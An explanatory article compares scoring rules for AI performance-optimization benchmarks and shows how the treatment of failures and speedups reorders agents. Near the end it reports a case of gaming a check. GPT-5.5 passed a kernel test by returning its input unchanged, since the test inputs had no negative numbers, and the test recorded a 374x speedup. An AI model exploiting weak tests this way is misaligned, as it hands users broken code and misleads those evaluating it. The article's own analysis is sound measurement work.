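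## Does the scoring rule change which agent looks best?

Two people can agree on which runs failed and still rank the agents differently if they use different scoring rules. Liu and colleagues published their Accelerate Bench results in enough detail for readers to try other rules and see how much the choice matters.

### How Accelerate Bench works

Each of the benchmark's 32 tasks starts from a working scientific program, such as a simulation of air flowing over a wing, an ocean model or a genome assembler. The agent has eight hours to make the program faster without changing what it computes. It can edit the code and build settings, and it can run a public test any number of times to check the output and time the program on a few sample inputs. A separate grader then rebuilds the final program and runs it on inputs the agent hasn't seen.

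If the original program takes time B and the agent's version takes time T, the reward is

1 − T ÷ B if the new program is correct and faster, and 0 otherwise

The reward for a successful run is the share of the original running time that the agent's program saves. A program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5, one that runs 10 times as fast earns 0.9, and one that runs 100 times as fast earns 0.99. An agent's score is its average reward over the 32 tasks, counting failed runs as zero.

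An agent that returns the original program therefore scores the same as one that breaks it. Agents start from a working program, so it is fairly easy for them to finish with a correct one. In version 1.1, 16 agents (each a model paired with a harness) had one scored run per task, and 472 of the 512 results were correct. Every agent got between 26 and 32 tasks right, but their scores ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%.

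### What separates the agents

Dividing a score by the completion rate gives the average saving per correct program:

| Agent | Correct programs | Saving per correct program | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 of 32 | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 of 32 | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 28 of 32 | 48.6% | 42.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 32 of 32 | 37.9% | 37.9% |

Kimi K3 ranks higher than GPT-6.1 Terra, even though it returned four broken programs and Terra returned none. Its completion rate is 0.875 times Terra's, but its saving per correct program is 1.28 times Terra's. Multiplying these ratios shows that Kimi K3's score is 1.12 times Terra's.

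Counting the time that failures waste can change which agent ranks first. Kimi K3 leads Terra by 4.6 points, but its failure rate is 12.5 percentage points higher, so Terra overtakes it once each failure wastes more than about 37% of the original running time. Someone who runs a new program once, finds that the output is wrong and goes back to the old version could easily lose that much, while someone who tests the program before running it a thousand times would barely notice the loss.

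The scoring rule changes the order of the top two agents. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 save almost the same amount per correct program, but Sonnet 5.5 leads by eight points when failures count as zero, because Opus 5.5 had four failed runs. Anthropic's safety system stopped three of those four. An average over successful runs alone would put Opus 5.5 slightly ahead.

In general, a composite score mostly reflects whichever component has the larger proportional difference between agents. On Accelerate Bench, the highest completion rate is 1.23 times the lowest, while the highest saving per correct program is more than twice the lowest, so the ranking mostly reflects speedup. The formula itself doesn't favor speed. If completion rates had ranged from 20% to 80% and every agent had saved about half the running time, the same formula would have ranked the agents almost entirely by completion.

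### Robots that differ in speed, and robots that differ in success

Both patterns appear in one set of results in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, the 2021 paper that proposed replacing distance with time in SPL. Its measure multiplies success (1 or 0) by the fastest possible time divided by the robot's actual time. The researchers trained six simulated robots to cross scanned buildings. Two had to stop whenever they turned, while the other four could turn as they moved. The researchers used two training methods, and the second gradually stopped rewarding the robots for following the shortest path.

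The table compares three of the six robots, with scores out of 100. The last two columns cover only the trips that all six completed, which were 87% of the total.

| Robot | Success rate | Time score | SPL | Time score, shared trips | SPL, shared trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops to turn, first method | 94.2% | 65.8 | 88.4 | 71.3 | 95.1 |
| Turns while moving, first method | 93.2% | 82.2 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
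| Turns while moving, second method | 98.8% | 88.9 | 88.1 | 93.7 | 91.6 |

According to the paper, both scores are highly correlated with success rate because every failed trip scores zero. This makes it harder to compare robots that fail at different rates, so the researchers recalculated the scores on shared trips.

But how closely a score follows the success rate depends on which robots are compared. The second training method raised the turning robot's time score from 82.2 to 88.9, and about three-quarters of that gain came from completing more trips. The robot that stops to turn has a low time score mainly because it is slow. It succeeded slightly more often than the first turning robot but scored 16 points lower.

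SPL gives a third result, a near tie between the robot that stops to turn (88.4) and the better of the turning robots (88.1). On shared trips, the robot that stops leads by 3.5 points because it takes shorter paths, but its extra failures cancel most of that lead in the overall score.

### Same zero, different winner

Liu and colleagues also report each agent's geometric mean speedup, the 32nd root of the product of its 32 speedups. A program that is broken or no faster counts as 1×. By this measure Opus 5.5 comes first, at 3.94×, and Sonnet 5.5 second, at 3.83×.

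The two measures treat failures the same way, since a speedup of 1× means the user keeps the original program and saves nothing. They differ in how much they reward very large speedups. Raising a task's speedup from 10× to 100× adds only 0.09 to its reward but doubles its contribution to the logarithm of the geometric mean. Opus 5.5's 28 correct programs had a geometric mean speedup of about 4.8×, enough to make up for its four failures. Kimi K3 also gains, moving from seventh to third.

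Which measure is better depends on what the user wants. If a simulation takes an hour, a 10× speedup saves 54 minutes, and a 100× speedup saves only about five minutes more. But a laboratory that wants to run as many simulations as possible on one computer could run ten times as many with the 100× speedup as with the 10× speedup.

Scores based on a threshold can change an agent's rank even more. GPT-6.1 Terra reached at least 1.25 times the original speed on 75% of tasks, which puts it joint fourth of the 16 agents. It reached 2× on only 25% of tasks, the lowest share of any agent, yet it is joint fourth again at 5×. Failed runs score zero under all three thresholds. Each of the 32 tasks is worth about three percentage points, so a few programs that fall just short of a threshold can move an agent many places.

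### How much of the ranking is luck

Small differences between scores may be due to chance in any case. GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview each ran the full set of tasks three times, and their scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. If other agents vary by similar amounts, two equally good agents could easily finish 4 or 5 points apart after one run each, which is about the size of Kimi K3's 4.6-point lead over Terra.

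The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. To estimate it, Liu and colleagues drew 32 tasks at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gaps between agents. They did this 10,000 times:

| Comparison | Lead | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 5.5 over Opus 5.5 | 8.0 points | 0.0 to 17.3 |
| Opus 5.5 over GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.2 points | 0.1 to 18.2 |

Sonnet 5.5 was clearly ahead of every agent from other companies, with the low end of each interval at 13.4 points or more. Below the top two, no agent was clearly ahead of the next one down. Of the 120 pairs of agents, 64 had an interval that excluded zero. These intervals leave out variation between runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

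The starting programs could also have been unfairly slow. To check, the researchers tried standard build and runtime settings on each program without changing its source code. Only one of the 32 programs became more than 1.25 times as fast. Measuring the agents against these tuned versions lowered their scores by 0.5 to 2.4 points and changed their order only slightly.

### Changing the score for a failure

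Liu and colleagues tested their scoring rule more thoroughly on version 1.0, which had 12 agents. GPT-6 Astra stayed first when they ignored savings below various minimums, from 1% to 20%. They also tried replacing the saving with the logarithm of the speedup. GPT-6 Astra stayed first with each of the five caps they tried, but Hy4-Preview took first place when there was no cap, because two tasks with very large speedups then supplied 38% of all the points instead of 22%.

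All these rules still treat a failure as no speedup, so they don't show what would happen if failures counted for more or less. Of the 384 published task results in version 1.0, 59 were failures and another 39 were correct programs that were no faster. The table uses these results to rank the agents with failures scored as zero, left out, or scored as −1. A score of −1 treats a failure as wasting as much time as the original program takes to run, which is the same penalty as in PAR2.

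| Agent | Failed tasks | Rank, failures score 0 | Rank, failures left out | Rank, failures score −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hy4-Preview | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 3 (tie) | 4 (tie) | 4 (tie) |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 5 | 3 (tie) | 4 (tie) | 4 (tie) |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
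| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Hy3 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The top two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview, and the last agent keep their ranks however failures are scored. The top two stay ahead because they have both the fewest failures and the largest savings per correct program.

The scoring rule matters most for the two GLM models. GLM-5.3 failed a quarter of its tasks but saved 37.5% of the running time on the others. GLM-5.3-Flash failed only three tasks and saved 30.2% on the others. With failures counted as zero, they score 28.1% and 27.3%. The order reverses if the penalty for each failure is more than about 5% of the original running time, so a user who cared at all about broken programs would probably prefer the Flash model. But GLM-5.3 ran each task only once, and rewards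 for the same agent on the same task typically varied by 7 to 13 points between runs, so another run could change the comparison.

Comparing agents only on shared successes, as the navigation researchers did, works badly here. All 12 agents returned a correct program on just 11 of the 32 tasks. On those 11, Gemini-3.8-Flash falls from joint third to eighth, because the comparison leaves out many of its best results.

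### How other optimization benchmarks score failures

Other benchmarks in which models try to speed up software use different scoring rules. *KernelBench* (2025) tests whether models can write fast GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. Its measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the standard version. With p set to 1, a broken kernel and a correct but slower one both score zero, and a kernel that is 1% faster counts as much as one that is ten times as fast. With p set to 0, the measure is the completion rate.

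*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter standard. Its 102 tasks come from real improvements that expert programmers made to widely used software, and an agent succeeds only if its change is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed. The best model tested, Claude 4.0, made correct changes on 70% of tasks but succeeded on fewer than 5%. Most of its zeros therefore came from working programs that weren't fast enough, and readers who took a zero to mean a broken program would have badly underestimated how dependable the model was.

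*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) also compares agents with experts, but it gives credit for smaller gains. On each of the benchmark's 498 tasks, an agent's score is its speedup divided by the expert's. If the agent breaks the program's tests or submits nothing, the benchmark scores it as if the code hadn't changed. On a task where the expert made the program five times as fast, a failure scores 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2.

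| Benchmark | Failed run | Correct but no faster | Much faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate Bench | 0 | 0 | Approaches 1 |
| KernelBench, with p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GSO | 0 | 0 | 1, if at least 95% of the expert's speed |
| SWE-fficiency | 1 ÷ expert's speedup | 1 ÷ expert's speedup | Above 1 if faster than the expert |

#### One failure that costs two-thirds of the score

SWE-fficiency averages results with the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1 ÷ result. A single zero would bring the whole score to zero, so it couldn't score failures as zero without changing how it averages. Ma and colleagues set a minimum of 0.001 per task for a similar reason.

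Even with that minimum, one failure can sharply lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and fails on one where the expert made the program at least 1,000 times as fast. Its score is 498 ÷ (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. An ordinary average with failures scored as zero would give 0.998. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000×, so such tasks do exist.

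Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they compared each agent's speedup on each task in version 1.0 with the best that any agent had reached, again using a harmonic mean. Kimi K3 fell to last place, well behind Hy3, although its ordinary score was almost twice Hy3's. It had failed a task on which another agent reached an 89× speedup, and this failure made up about 59% of the sum that determined its score.

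The scoring rule also changes which model ranks first on SWE-fficiency. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best official score, at 0.225, and the lowest failure rate, at 9%. GPT-5.2 was third, at 0.148, but it beat the expert on 52% of tasks, compared with 43% for Opus 4.5. If the score counted only the tasks where a model beat the expert, which is close to GSO's rule, GPT-5.2 would rank first, Gemini 3 Pro would rise from sixth to second, and Opus 4.5 would fall to fourth.

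Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, compared eight agents that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. The two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs of agents differently. Some of these differences may come from the benchmarks' different tasks. But when the researchers kept SWE-fficiency's tasks and only limited how much a very poor result could count, six of the eight agents changed rank. Under SWE-fficiency's official scoring rule, an agent's ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score.

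The expert solutions are another source of error. Chen and colleagues reran them three times on each of four types of cloud computer. Only 39 of GSO's 102 solutions met the benchmark's own standard for a valid speedup in every run, compared with 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498.

#### When failing scores better than succeeding

If most correct programs are slower than the original, scoring a failure as no speedup ranks it above most correct programs. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested seven models on KernelBench's tasks with stricter checks and a faster baseline. GPT-5.5's correct kernels had an average speedup of 1.43× under the usual test and 0.88× under the new one. No other model did better.

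| Model | Correct | Speedup of correct kernels | Correct and faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88× | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80× | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48× | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60× | 42.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47× | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57× | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61× | 39.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads in every column, but the order below it changes. Gemini 3 Flash is second for correctness, sixth for speed and third for the share of kernels that are both correct and faster. Sonnet 4.6 is third for speed and last for that share.

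Zhang and colleagues leave failures out of the speedup average. If they counted each failure as 1×, Opus 4.8's average would rise from 0.60× to 0.64×, and a model that failed every task would score 1.00× and beat GPT-5.5. Accelerate Bench avoids this problem by also counting correct but slower programs as 1×. That makes sense if users can measure the speed themselves and keep the old version when the new one is slower.

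Stricter checks matter because a false success can look like an enormous speedup. One task was to replace every negative number in a set with zero. The usual test inputs contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, and the test recorded a speedup of 374×. The new checks include negative inputs and count this kernel as a failure. Under Accelerate Bench's formula, such a false success could add at most 1 point to the total before averaging, but it could account for almost all of an ordinary average of speedups.

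*FastKernels* (2026), a newer benchmark for GPU kernels, reports speed, correctness and coverage separately and by default ranks agents by the product of the three scores. Coverage rewards agents whose kernels apply broadly. Users who disagree with the default can rank agents by whichever score matters most to them.
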